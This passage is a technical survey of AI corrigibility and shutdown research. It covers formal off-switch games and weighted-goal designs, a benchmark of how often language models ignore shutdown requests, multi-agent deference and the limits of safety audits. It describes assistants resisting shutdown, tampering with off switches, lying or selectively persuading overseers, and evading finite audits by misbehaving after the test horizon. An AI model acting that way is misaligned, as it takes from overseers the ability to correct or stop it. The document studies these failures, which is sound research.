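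Of the chatbot's four simple policies, only the one that leaves users alone and does as they ask satisfies the constraints. Even if the designers set R to the length of the conversation, the chatbot would still have to choose that policy over the other three. The constraints also rule out the manipulation in the previous example, however large γ is.

Carey and Everitt themselves raise the main objection, which is that the assistant needs both the human's true utility function and an accurate model of the world to check vigilance and caution. Designers who had that function would have much less need for shutdown requests. People also wanted corrigible assistants partly to protect against mistakes in the utility function, so a design that requires the correct function isn't a satisfactory solution.

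They reply that designers can try to approximate vigilance and caution without knowing the utility function, using methods such as debate between AI advisers or penalties for irreversible effects. The formal definition then specifies what those methods have to achieve. This is a reasonable research plan, but Proposition 19 no longer applies once the constraints are approximate.

The objection does not apply to the obedience constraint, which is defined without reference to the human's utility. If the designers get the utility function wrong, the assistant may misjudge whether the overseer is vigilant, but it still has to stop when she asks, unlike the CIRL assistant with a sign error.

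### Nayebi's five goals

Nayebi's design also keeps obedience separate from the human's preferences. Overman and Bayati point out that it does not require the assistant to be uncertain about those preferences, so learning more about them does not make the assistant defer less.

In the one-round game, the assistant sends a message, then acts, waits for approval or switches itself off. Five goals determine its score:

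1. *Wait for approval* (U₁): +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. *Keep the switch usable* (U₂): 0 if the chance that the off switch works stays the same, and as low as −1 if it changes.
3. *Tell the truth* (U₃): +1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Limit impact* (U₄): 0 for no impact and as low as −1, using a version of attainable utility preservation based on the assistant's beliefs.
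5. *Do the task* (U₅): the value of the outcome, between −B and B.

The assistant maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and must satisfy three conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B / c) α₅

Here c is the smallest impact penalty above zero. The second goal needs no separate condition because, in this game, waiting never disables the switch.

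If the weights are 35, 30, 22, 21 and 1, with B = 1 and c = 0.1, the right-hand sides are 33.5, 11.5 and 20, so all three conditions hold.

### Why the best policy waits

By Theorem 1, every optimal policy under these conditions waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible.

The proof takes a policy that sometimes commits a fault and corrects only that fault. It then compares the highest score possible with the fault to the lowest score possible after the correction. If the lowest corrected score is higher, no policy with the fault can be optimal.

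| Fault | Best score with the fault | Worst score after correcting it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting or switching off without waiting | −35 + 22 + 1 = −12 | 35 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −9 | 3 |
| Lying while waiting | 35 − 22 + 1 = 14 | 35 + 22 − 21 − 1 = 35 | 21 |
| Causing an impact of 0.1 | 35 + 22 − 2.1 + 1 = 55.9 | 35 + 22 − 1 = 56 | 0.1 |

The first comparison is more pessimistic than necessary because it allows the corrected assistant to keep lying. An assistant that waits, tells the truth and has no impact scores at least 56, far above −12. The third comparison is much closer, since an impact of 0.1 lowers the score by 2.1, only slightly more than the difference of 2 between the best and worst task outcomes.

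The third comparison also assumes that the assistant can always find a truthful message that leads to no impact. But Nayebi calculates impact after the human has replied, and an approved update that overwrites the old system has the same impact whatever the assistant said. The assistant can reduce that impact only by persuading her to refuse. If refusal has no impact and is worth 0, it scores 35 + 22 = 57, while an approved update with the highest possible task value scores 55.9. An assistant that followed these goals literally could therefore talk people out of useful work by telling them only discouraging truths.

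### From obedience to benefit

Proposition 3 adds the two conditions that the assistant's goals do not guarantee. If the overseer is vigilant and shutdown is worth at least zero on average at the start, the human's expected utility is at least zero. The assistant is obedient because it always waits, by Theorem 1, and a refusal stops the action under the rules of the game. The bound then follows from obedience and the two conditions by Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6.

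The goals are of limited help with vigilance. An assistant that sends no message has made no false statement, so it gets the maximum score for honesty. Only the task goal, which has the lowest weight, gives it a reason to tell the overseer anything useful.

In the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, the best average without messages is 1.75. If an assistant that always waits can truthfully say which version its code is for, the user approves only in the two cases where the code matches her computer, and the average rises to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Always waiting therefore doesn't lower the average in this game, provided the assistant can send messages and its impact goal doesn't interfere.

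The task goal is less helpful if the designers specified it badly. In the last step of Nayebi's proof, the assistant chooses the truthful message with the highest expected task score, given how the human is likely to respond. A sales assistant rewarded for completed orders might mention only a product's advantages. The benefit theorem still applies if the overseer is vigilant by her own values, but she has to recognize for herself that the assistant's messages are selective.

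### How much of the result the design assumes

Theorem 1's proof that the assistant defers is less surprising than it might sound, because the designer rewards waiting directly and gives that reward the largest weight. The theorem shows that the assistant's other goals can't outweigh it. The off-switch theorem instead derives waiting from the assistant's wish to benefit the human.

Unlike Carey and Everitt's model, Nayebi's one-round game gives the assistant no decision after the request, so the rules of the game enforce a refusal and the five goals don't have to. In practice, developers would have to build that enforcement, for example as a permission system that the assistant can't bypass.

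The 2025 paper defines the shutdown states as the states that follow a refusal or a switch-off. By that definition the switch always works, even when the assistant carries on regardless, so the second goal can never detect a broken switch. Nayebi's workshop version, published in February 2026, fixes this by recording separately whether the assistant is on or off. It also measures the assistant's impact against a world that keeps changing while the assistant does nothing, instead of the frozen world assumed in the earlier version, and suggests a penalty for changing the assistant's own goals or weights.

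Nayebi argues for separate goals with a proof that no single reward can meet all the 2015 criteria in a certain class of worlds. But in those worlds the assistant can rewrite its reward to be more than twice any genuine one, and any assistant that maximises reward would do so. His five goals also add up to a single number, and his one-round game leaves out the option to rewrite the reward. The proof shows that this option is dangerous, but not that separating the goals makes it safe.

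Requiring approval for every action also has drawbacks. The assistant loses points even for switching itself off, so it has to ask about an action it already knows is harmful. In Overman and Bayati's smart-lock task, constant checking left the user worse off than having no assistant. Frequent questions may also make the user less vigilant than Proposition 3 requires, as the declining attention of Anthropic's testers suggests.

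### When the assistant learns its goals imperfectly

Developers would have to train an assistant to pursue these goals, and training is never exact. Theorem 2 allows for two kinds of error. The model error is the largest difference, over all possible histories, between the learned total score and the true one. The planning error is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best achievable average score. The total error is

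ε = planning error + 4 × model error.

The assistant fails if it acts or switches off without waiting, lies, or has an impact penalty. The theorem uses the three margins from the table above:

P(failure) ≤ (1/3 + 1/21 + 1/0.1) × ε ≈ 10.4ε.

The proof reuses the corrections behind Theorem 1. If the assistant lies with probability p, correcting the lies would raise its average score by at least 21p. A nearly optimal policy can be improved only slightly, so p must be small.

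A total error of 0.01 therefore allows a failure probability of up to 10.4 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the impact goal. The bound on acting or switching off without approval is 0.33 per cent, and the bound on lying is 0.05 per cent. Once the total error reaches about 0.096, the overall bound is 100 per cent, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

With perfect planning, the bound falls to 1 per cent only if the model error is below about 0.00024. The total score can range from −109 to 58, so the error must be less than about one part in 700,000 of that range. Nayebi's factor of 4 is larger than necessary. A factor of 2 is enough if we measure the planning error by the learned goals, but that only doubles the permitted model error.

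Designers can widen the margins by raising the higher weights, but this also magnifies any errors in the learned goals. If each learned goal can be wrong by up to e, and the errors can add up, the model error is e times the sum of the weights. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so the sum is more than 4α₄. The margin for impact is less than cα₄. With Nayebi's factor of 4, the bound on failure is therefore more than 16e / c, or 160e when c = 0.1. No choice of weights can bring the bound down to 1 per cent unless e is below about 0.00006.

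This accuracy has to hold in every possible history. Nayebi's abstract describes the error as mean-squared, which is a kind of average, but Theorem 2 requires a limit on the largest error. If a learned goal were very accurate on average but badly wrong in one rare situation, the theorem would guarantee little or nothing.

The same theorem limits how much the human can lose. Let g be her average utility when the assistant does not fail. She still benefits if

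ε ≤ g / ((B + g) × 10.4).

In the server example, a vigilant overseer gains 2.3 and the largest loss is 20. Dividing both by 20 to make B equal to 1 gives g = 0.115, so the total error can be at most about 0.0099. If an update could also wipe the customer records, a loss of 100,000, g falls to about 0.000023 and the permitted error falls to about 0.000002.

### Priorities that no amount of work can outweigh

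Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that finite weights are unsuitable for shutdown. They consider an assistant that gets a bonus γ, on top of the value of its tasks, for following the human's instruction to stay on or switch off. To secure obedience, γ must exceed anything the assistant could gain by disobeying.

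If each task is worth up to 1 and the obedience bonus γ is 5, an assistant that can complete six more tasks by ignoring a shutdown request can gain 6 and loses only 5. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of tasks, which may have no limit. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient option then has infinite value and the assistant can't tell good work from bad. Benavoli and his co-authors instead have the assistant compare obedience first, and compare tasks only between equally obedient options. Economists call this a *lexicographic* ordering because it works like the order of words in a dictionary.

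Nayebi's score, which he also calls lexicographic, is a weighted sum. It behaves like a strict ordering only while the task value stays within ±B. The weights in the example meet his conditions only if B is below 1.05. If the task could be worth 6, the fourth weight would have to exceed 120.

A strict ordering removes this limit, but it gives the higher goal priority even when the risk to that goal is tiny. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" strictly above fetching coffee. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive to the café. They argue that strict priority suits shutdown better, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. By the same reasoning, strict priority suits Nayebi's impact goal less well, since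 nearly every useful action has some uncertain side effect.

They also warn against learning the ordering from people's choices. If the training data does not record whether a person had asked for shutdown, the assistant learns whichever choice was more common, so if most examples favour staying on, it will prefer to stay on even after a shutdown request. They recommend that designers build in the priority for shutdown and have the assistant learn only the value of the tasks.

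### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent with ordinary preferences will usually want to interfere with its shutdown button. In Thorstad's account of the proof, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Suppose these choices lead to a press with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, respectively. If the agent expects a utility of 10 without a press and 4 with one, the choices have expected utilities of 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so it makes a press less likely. If it prefers the outcome after a press, it makes a press more likely.

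An agent has no reason to interfere with its shutdown only if it values shutting down and continuing to run equally. Thornley also showed that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one to the other.

Five of the theorem's six assumptions are fairly standard principles of consistent choice. The sixth is that the agent's preferences depend only on the results, not on whether it has tampered with the button. Nayebi's design drops this assumption, since its second goal penalises any change in whether the switch works. In the example, tampering gains 9.4 − 7 = 2.4, so any penalty above 2.4 prevents it. If the outcomes were worth a hundred times as much, the penalty would have to exceed 240, so the difficulty with finite weights arises here too.

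Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the human's request. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when asked. The request can change the agent's beliefs by suggesting that continuing is dangerous. An agent that cares about human preferences may also value respecting the request for its own sake, which violates the sixth assumption.

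This is a good reply to anyone who uses the theorem to predict that AI systems will resist shutdown. But it doesn't guarantee obedience, because an agent that gives some weight to human preferences may give more to its task. Designers still need to give obedience enough weight.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes that developers give an AI the goal of shutting itself down and keep it in a sandbox that prevents this. An AI that became capable enough to break out would then shut itself down before it became capable of serious harm. The paper gives an informal theorem that developers following this plan would never create a dangerously capable AI. The theorem assumes that capabilities don't jump past the warning stage, that the AI has the intended goal, and that people don't push ahead after a shutdown. The proposal deliberately breaks the 2015 criterion against giving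 an assistant a reason to press its own shutdown button.

### A design that needs only a small bonus

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) avoids large weights by changing what the assistant predicts. The assistant can refuse shutdown requests without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value the action would have had if the assistant had refused shutdown, whether or not it does, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts.

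Suppose an assistant has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request, and a detour takes it past a button that blocks such requests.

| Route | Response to requests | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct | Accept | 6 | 10 + δ |
| Detour to the button | Refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button | Accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

Under the original goal, the assistant goes straight to its target and refuses requests. If the designers forbid refusal, it takes the detour. With the new reward, it goes straight to the target and accepts requests for any δ above zero. The assistant considers only its immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the future.

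Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance, as long as the goal does not include its own preservation. Blocking requests must also leave the assistant worse off, or it might block them. The design also needs accurate predictions, because an error larger than δ could make refusing look better than accepting.

Hudson claims only that the assistant meets Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience. Whether it also meets their conditions of vigilance and caution depends on its original goal. Unlike Nayebi's assistant, it does not have to ask before every action, so the overseer has fewer questions to answer but has to notice problems without being asked.

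### How often language models comply

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often current language models obey shutdown requests. They inserted requests into records of partly finished work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. The 63,000 tests used SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, which are sets of programming and command-line tasks, and SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions with software developers.

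The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. In smaller experiments, the researchers removed the means of checking, and also hid unauthorised requests in the data the models were working on. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not comply, could check the source | Did not comply, could not check | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
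|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the non-compliance without a check may therefore reflect doubt about who sent the request. Such doubt is sometimes justified, and the AI models that complied most readily with genuine requests also tended to stop for unauthorised ones. The formal models assume that every request comes from the overseer, so they leave out this problem.

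Doubt about whether the request was genuine does not explain all the non-compliance, since 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that it was. Biyani and colleagues found that some models explicitly put unfinished work first. Other cases look more like confusion. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the reply for postponing shutdown.

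These rates can be applied to the server example, although the tests did not involve dangerous updates. An assistant that ignored 3.6 per cent of requests would lower the overseer's average only from 2.3 to about 2.2. If one update in a thousand could also wipe the customer records, the same rate would lower her average to about −1.4.

Four of the models had no recorded non-compliance in 3,000 SWE-chat tests each. Even if those tests were independent, a model could have that record and still ignore up to about one request in a thousand. The uncertainty is greater because all 3,000 tests came from the same 50 sessions. If the assistant ignored one request in a thousand, the overseer in the customer-records example would still average about 2.2, but she would lose on average if the possible loss were 100 times larger.

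## Many rounds, copies and several assistants

An assistant that ignores one shutdown request in a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of ignoring at least one of the next thousand. Most of the guarantees so far cover a single request or a single round, but a real assistant may work for weeks, start other programs and share its overseer with other assistants. Nayebi's Theorem 3 is meant to cover both long periods and helper programs. Its bounds are mostly too weak to use, but a simpler argument recovers part of the guarantee that the human benefits.

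### A game of many rounds

The assistant and the human repeat the one-round game for up to T rounds, and both remember what they have seen. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is the discount factor.

A refusal ends the game and switches the assistant off for good, so the human can't refuse one action and keep the assistant for the next. In the server example, a fifth of updates produce reports with failures. An overseer who refuses all of those updates would keep the assistant for about five rounds and gain 5 × 2.3 = 11.5 in total, ignoring discounting. If each refusal cancelled only one update, she would gain 230 over a hundred rounds.

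The rule can give her a reason to approve harmful actions. If a failed update lost her 10 instead of 20, approving everything for a hundred rounds would gain her 100 × 0.3 = 30, which is more than she would get by stopping at the first failure.

The assistant can start a sub-agent, a new program with its own policy. Nayebi requires every sub-agent to shut down on request, leave the switch alone and start only sub-agents that do the same. Theorem 3 meets this requirement by definition, because the assistant can start only sub-agents that inherit its five goals.

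However, the theorem covers only the assistant's own faults. In the earlier example with a total error of 0.01, the assistant had at most a 0.33 per cent chance of acting or switching off without approval. For a hundred agents with the same bound, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 33 per cent.

The game also has a meter for gradual loss of control, which runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). Each action raises the meter by an amount the designer sets according to the action's risk, plus random noise that averages zero. A corrigible assistant must never take an action that makes the expected reading higher than it would be if the assistant did nothing.

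### The three claims of Theorem 3

The theorem uses the three margins from the one-round game, which were 3, 21 and 0.1 in the earlier example. Let M be the sum of the four higher weights and B times the fifth, which limits the size of the score in any round. It was 109 in that example. The theorem requires every margin to be larger than

2M × γ / (1 − γ).

Let ε be the planning error plus 4 / (1 − γ) times the model error, and let C be the sum of 1 / (margin − 2Mγ / (1 − γ)) over the three margins. The claims are then:

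1. *Failure.* The chance that the assistant acts or switches off without approval, lies or has an impact penalty in any round is at most ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).
2. *Loss of control.* If no such failure occurs, the chance that the meter ever exceeds a level λ is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)).
3. *Benefit.* If there are no errors, the human's gain over immediate shutdown is at least (g − B) × (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)). Here g is the lowest expected task value in any round without a failure, and B is the largest task value possible. Errors lower this bound further.

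### An assistant that hardly looks ahead

The condition on the margins is there because a fault in one round might raise the assistant's score in later ones. Under the first goal, an assistant that waits gets +1 and, read literally, one that is off gets 0. With the example weights, a shutdown loses the assistant 35 points in every later round, while a lie loses it 44 points once. Suppose the truth would make the human say no, and a lie that incurs no impact penalty would keep the assistant running for two more rounds. At γ = 0.9, waiting in those rounds would alone add about 35 × (0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 60 points, so the assistant scores higher by lying.

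The condition rules this out only for a very short-sighted assistant. As in the one-round bounds, the margin for impact is at most the fourth weight, α₄, and M is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore requires

α₄ > 8α₄ × γ / (1 − γ),

which holds only if γ is below 1/9. At that value, all later rounds together count for at most an eighth as much as the current one. Designers usually choose values close to 1 for agents that have to plan.

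Even the limit of 1/9 on γ depends on the smallest possible impact penalty, c, being 1. In general, the limit is c / (8 + c), which is 1/81 when c = 0.1. With the example weights, γ has to be below about 1/2,181.

In an appendix, Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 for c = 1 and says designers can reach it by raising α₄. But the first three weights have to stay above α₄, so they must rise too, and M grows at least four times as fast as α₄. For larger discount factors, he recommends reward clipping, which caps each round's score to limit the total from later rounds.

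Clipping also limits the margins. A margin is the difference between two scores in the same round, so it can't exceed the range the cap allows, while the later rounds together can be worth γ / (1 − γ) times that range. Once γ reaches 1/2, no margin can be sure to outweigh the later rounds. Capping later rounds more tightly than earlier ones doesn't help, because it has the same effect as a smaller discount factor.

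### Faults in late rounds

If γ is small enough and there are no errors, the first claim holds and the assistant never fails. With errors, the bound grows very quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the sum in the bound is about 1.1 billion, so ε × C would have to be below about 1 in 100 billion to keep the chance of failure under 1 per cent. Even if the theorem allowed γ = 0.99, the sum for a thousand rounds would be about 2.3 million.

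The growth reflects a real weakness in judging an assistant by its discounted total score. Suppose an assistant behaves perfectly for nine rounds and is certain to act without approval in the tenth. With the example weights, the fault lowers that round's score by at most 167 points. At γ = 0.1 the tenth round counts a billionth as much as the first, so the fault lowers the total by less than 0.0000002, and the assistant is still almost optimal by that score.

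The written proof of this claim also has a gap. It subtracts the largest possible later loss in full, even where a fault is unlikely, and its next line doesn't follow. The gap is easy to repair, because correcting a fault changes later rounds only when there was a fault to correct.

### The control meter

The second claim gives an overseer very little protection, though Nayebi is right that it keeps the probability strictly bounded away from 1. The meter never goes above 1, so only levels below 1 matter, and for those the bound is always above e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. The bound also gets weaker as the game gets longer. For levels close to 1, it is about 0.95 for ten rounds and 0.995 for a hundred.

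The definitions also conflict. The meter starts at 0 and is supposed to stay between 0 and 1, and the proof assumes that its expected value never rises. A meter that meets all these conditions can never leave 0. Any noise at the start would push it below 0. If a designer kept it from going below 0, the noise alone would raise its expected value, and the proof would no longer work.

A more practical problem is that the meter can rise even if the assistant avoids every failure on the theorem's list. If each approved action adds 0.02, the meter reaches 1 after fifty rounds, even though the assistant has asked permission every time, told the truth and had no impact penalty. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the assistant never raises the meter's expected reading, but none of the five goals involves the meter. In the workshop version, Nayebi explains that the meter is only a mathematical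 device for the proof and that the assistant gets no reward for keeping it low.

### A benefit bound that needs perfect results

The third claim fails for a simpler reason. Nayebi notes that the bound is useful only if g is at least B. But B is the largest value a task can have in one round, so g can't exceed it. If g is less than B, the bound is negative even for an assistant that makes no errors. If g equals B, every round has to go as well as possible, and the permitted error is zero.

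In the server example, B is 20. Even if g were 2.3, each round would contribute 2.3 − 20 = −17.7 to the bound. Over ten rounds at γ = 0.1, the theorem would guarantee only that the company ends up no more than 19.7 worse off than with an immediate shutdown.

The proof produces this result because it compares the worst outcome of using the assistant with the best conceivable outcome of shutting it down. The assumption of caution doesn't help, since it only limits how bad shutdown can be. A better bound would subtract the actual average value of shutdown, s, instead of B. Without errors, the human's gain is then at least (g − s) × (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)). With s = 0 and the same g, that is about +2.6.

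The November 2025 revision and the February 2026 workshop version both include the condition that g must be at least B. In the workshop version, Nayebi adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, and presents them as a guide to what developers should try to measure.

### What carries over to many rounds

Carey and Everitt's one-round proof still works if we apply it to the total value of continuing. Let o be everything the overseer has seen when she answers the first request. Let V(o) be the expected total if she follows her policy from there, and V₀(o) the expected total if the assistant goes off now. Suppose she says no whenever saying yes would give a lower expected total than V₀(o), and a no always turns the assistant off. After a no she gets V₀(o), and after a yes she expects at least that much. Averaging over everything she might see gives

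E[V] ≥ E[V₀].

On average, the human therefore does at least as well as she would with an immediate shutdown. This argument works for any discount factor, even when g is smaller than B. If immediate shutdown is worth at least zero on average, her expected total is also at least zero.

Someone still has to ensure that the assistant waits and obeys. One way is to use an assistant that considers only the current round's score, as in Hudson's design. Nayebi's one-round theorem then applies to each round separately, however much the human values the future. Such an assistant would plan poorly unless its task score included a forecast of later consequences, and that forecast would have to stay within ±B.

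The harder condition is vigilance, because the overseer now has to foresee everything the assistant will do. Suppose an update is worth +4 today but makes the company dependent on the assistant, so that next round stopping will be worth −15 and continuing −12. An overseer who looks at one round at a time approves the update, because 4 is more than 0, and then lets the assistant continue, because −12 is better than −15. Both choices are right under the one-round rule, but they total 4 − 12 = −8, so she should have rejected the update under the rule for total value.

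She also has to predict her own mistakes. If her attention will fade after fifty requests, she has to count the harm she will miss after that when she estimates the value of continuing. In principle, one correct decision at the start is enough for the guarantee, because it already accounts for her later mistakes. In practice, she would learn more as the work went on, so she should compare continuing with stopping at every round. If she judges correctly each time, she can expect to do at least as well from each round onward as she would by stopping there.

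### Assistants that somebody has modified

Attackers might overwrite an assistant's goals, so Nayebi also asks whether a program could inspect any modified assistant and decide whether it will ever break the rules of corrigibility. He proves that no such program can exist.

The proof relies on the halting problem. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P, disables its off switch if P stops, and does nothing else. A general safety checker could determine whether this agent ever misbehaves, and so whether P ever stops.

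For example, an agent might test each even number greater than 2 in turn and disable its off switch if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. To certify this agent as safe for all time, a checker would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists.

Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult oversight methods such as debate between AI advisers. A checker may be able to answer more questions with these methods, but one can build agents whose behaviour depends on even harder ones.

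Useful checks are still possible, because the result concerns only a checker that is right about every possible agent over unlimited time. Developers can prove particular agents safe, or use a checker that rejects some safe agents along with the dangerous ones. Such a checker might accept only programs that send every command through a permission system the programs can't alter. Nayebi doubts that people will restrict their agents to a class that a checker can handle, and prefers checks that cover a fixed number of steps and allow some chance of error.

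### What a finite test can certify

In Nayebi's test, a verifier runs the agent many times in a simulator, for up to H steps each time. Each run scores 1 if the agent misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier adds random noise to each score to protect users' privacy, averages the results and declares the agent safe if the average is below 1/4.

According to Proposition 5, this test can quickly decide whether the chance of misbehaviour within H steps is exactly zero. But an agent that misbehaves in one run in ten has an average score of about 0.1, so it will usually pass. The test gives the right answer when the agent and its environment involve no randomness, because every run then has the same result.

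A better threshold wouldn't fix this. An agent could guess a random solution to a hard puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its chance of misbehaving would then be zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A quick test that worked for all such agents would solve every NP-complete problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Sampling can still give an upper bound on how often an agent misbehaves. If n independent runs without noise are all clean, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For a thousand clean runs, that bound is roughly 0.3 per cent. In the customer-records example, the overseer benefits only if the rate is below about 2.3 in 100,000, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 130,000 clean runs.

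The noise makes rare events much harder to find. At the weakest privacy setting, its standard deviation is about 1.4, while the score itself is only 0 or 1. Without noise, 3,000 runs in which the event never occurs are enough to rule out a rate above one in a thousand. With noise, reducing the standard error to half that rate would take about 8 million runs.

An agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave will pass the audit no matter how many runs the verifier makes, and so will one that misbehaves only in conditions the simulator leaves out. In slides from January 2026, Nayebi recommends repeating the audits and says that whether a given chance of failure is acceptable depends on where people use the agent. Repeated audits can catch an agent that changes over time, but each audit covers only the steps within its horizon.

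Nayebi also suggests that a company could have its agent checked without showing the verifier the agent's model weights. The proof doesn't support this, because the verifier in the proof runs the agent and so must have a copy of it.

### Assistants that defer alone but not together

Sub-agents with the right goals may still behave differently in a group than they would alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies several assistants that share one overseer. As in the original off-switch game, each assistant can act, wait for the overseer's decision or switch itself off. The assistants choose at the same time, without communicating.

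In the main example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different assistant. Running neither is worth 0. If both run, they share one budget, so the result is 0.4 times the value of the first campaign plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each assistant expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer knows the true values but sometimes chooses wrongly. When one of two options is better by 1, she picks it about 73 per cent of the time.

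The table shows what each assistant expects the firm to get, with the first assistant's estimate first. The estimates differ only because the assistants disagree about the campaigns.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

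If the second assistant is off, the first prefers to wait, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. Likewise, the second prefers to wait when the first is off. But if both are waiting, the first does better by acting, because 0.41 is more than 0.39. The second then does better by acting too, because 0.10 is more than 0.03. Once both act, neither can do better by changing its own choice, which makes this combination a Nash equilibrium, the only one in this table.

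Each assistant acts to prevent a mistake it thinks the overseer might make. If the first assistant waits while the second acts, the overseer might run only the second campaign, which the first assistant expects to lose money. The first assistant can prevent this by acting too.

The firm can lose a lot from this, however vigilant the overseer is, because she never gets to choose which campaigns to run. Suppose the first campaign would really earn 2 and the second would lose 3. Running both gives 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1. If both assistants had waited, she would have run only the first campaign about 84 per cent of the time, for an average of about 1.6.

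If the overseer never made mistakes, each assistant would do at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching itself off, whatever the other assistant did. Waiting would leave her every option that acting or switching off would leave, and she would pick the best one.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example where the assistants serve different countries during a cyber crisis. If both wait, each country gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. An assistant that thinks the other will wait with probability q expects 2 + 4q from waiting and 3 + q from acting, so it waits only if q is at least 1/3. If each assistant distrusts the other enough to put q below 1/3, both act, even though both countries would do better if both waited.

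### When deference carries over

Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of assistants that each defer when alone also defer when together, if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the separate values. Under the paper's model of the overseer's mistakes, what the other assistants do then adds the same amount to the value of each of an assistant's options, so it can't change which option is best.

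Small departures from a simple sum can break the result. For an assistant whose estimate of an action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is best when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β),

where β measures how noisy the overseer's choices are. With σ and β both 1, the assistant waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose two copies of an assistant each expect 0.4 from their own action and from the other's, and doing both adds a bonus of 0.15. Each copy waits when alone. If one acts, the other's action is worth 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 on average, so the other acts too. Identical copies with identical beliefs can therefore fail to defer as a group.

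Whether an assistant acts or waits depends on how much its action adds, given what the others are doing. In the advertising example, when the second assistant acts, the first expects its own campaign to add 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. This is above the limit for waiting, 0.32 / 2 = 0.16, so the first assistant acts too. Sharing the budget makes it less uncertain about its effect, and it values that effect more because it expects the other campaign to do poorly.

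Communication might help. If the two assistants pooled their estimates and both came to expect 0 from each campaign, with the same uncertainty as before, each would prefer to wait, whatever the other did. But Agrawal and colleagues warn that assistants might also use it to mislead each other, and they leave open what happens when assistants learn from each other's behaviour or answer to different people.

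Designers can avoid the problem by rewarding each assistant directly for waiting, as in Nayebi's one-round design. That reward outweighs anything an assistant could gain by acting first, whatever the others do. The overseer then has to judge the requests together. Suppose one assistant proposes to install an update and another proposes to delete old backups. Each action alone is worth +1, but together they are worth −20, because the update is faulty and the company can't undo it without the backups. An overseer who judges each request as if the other didn't exist approves both and loses 20, although both assistants would have stopped if she had said no.
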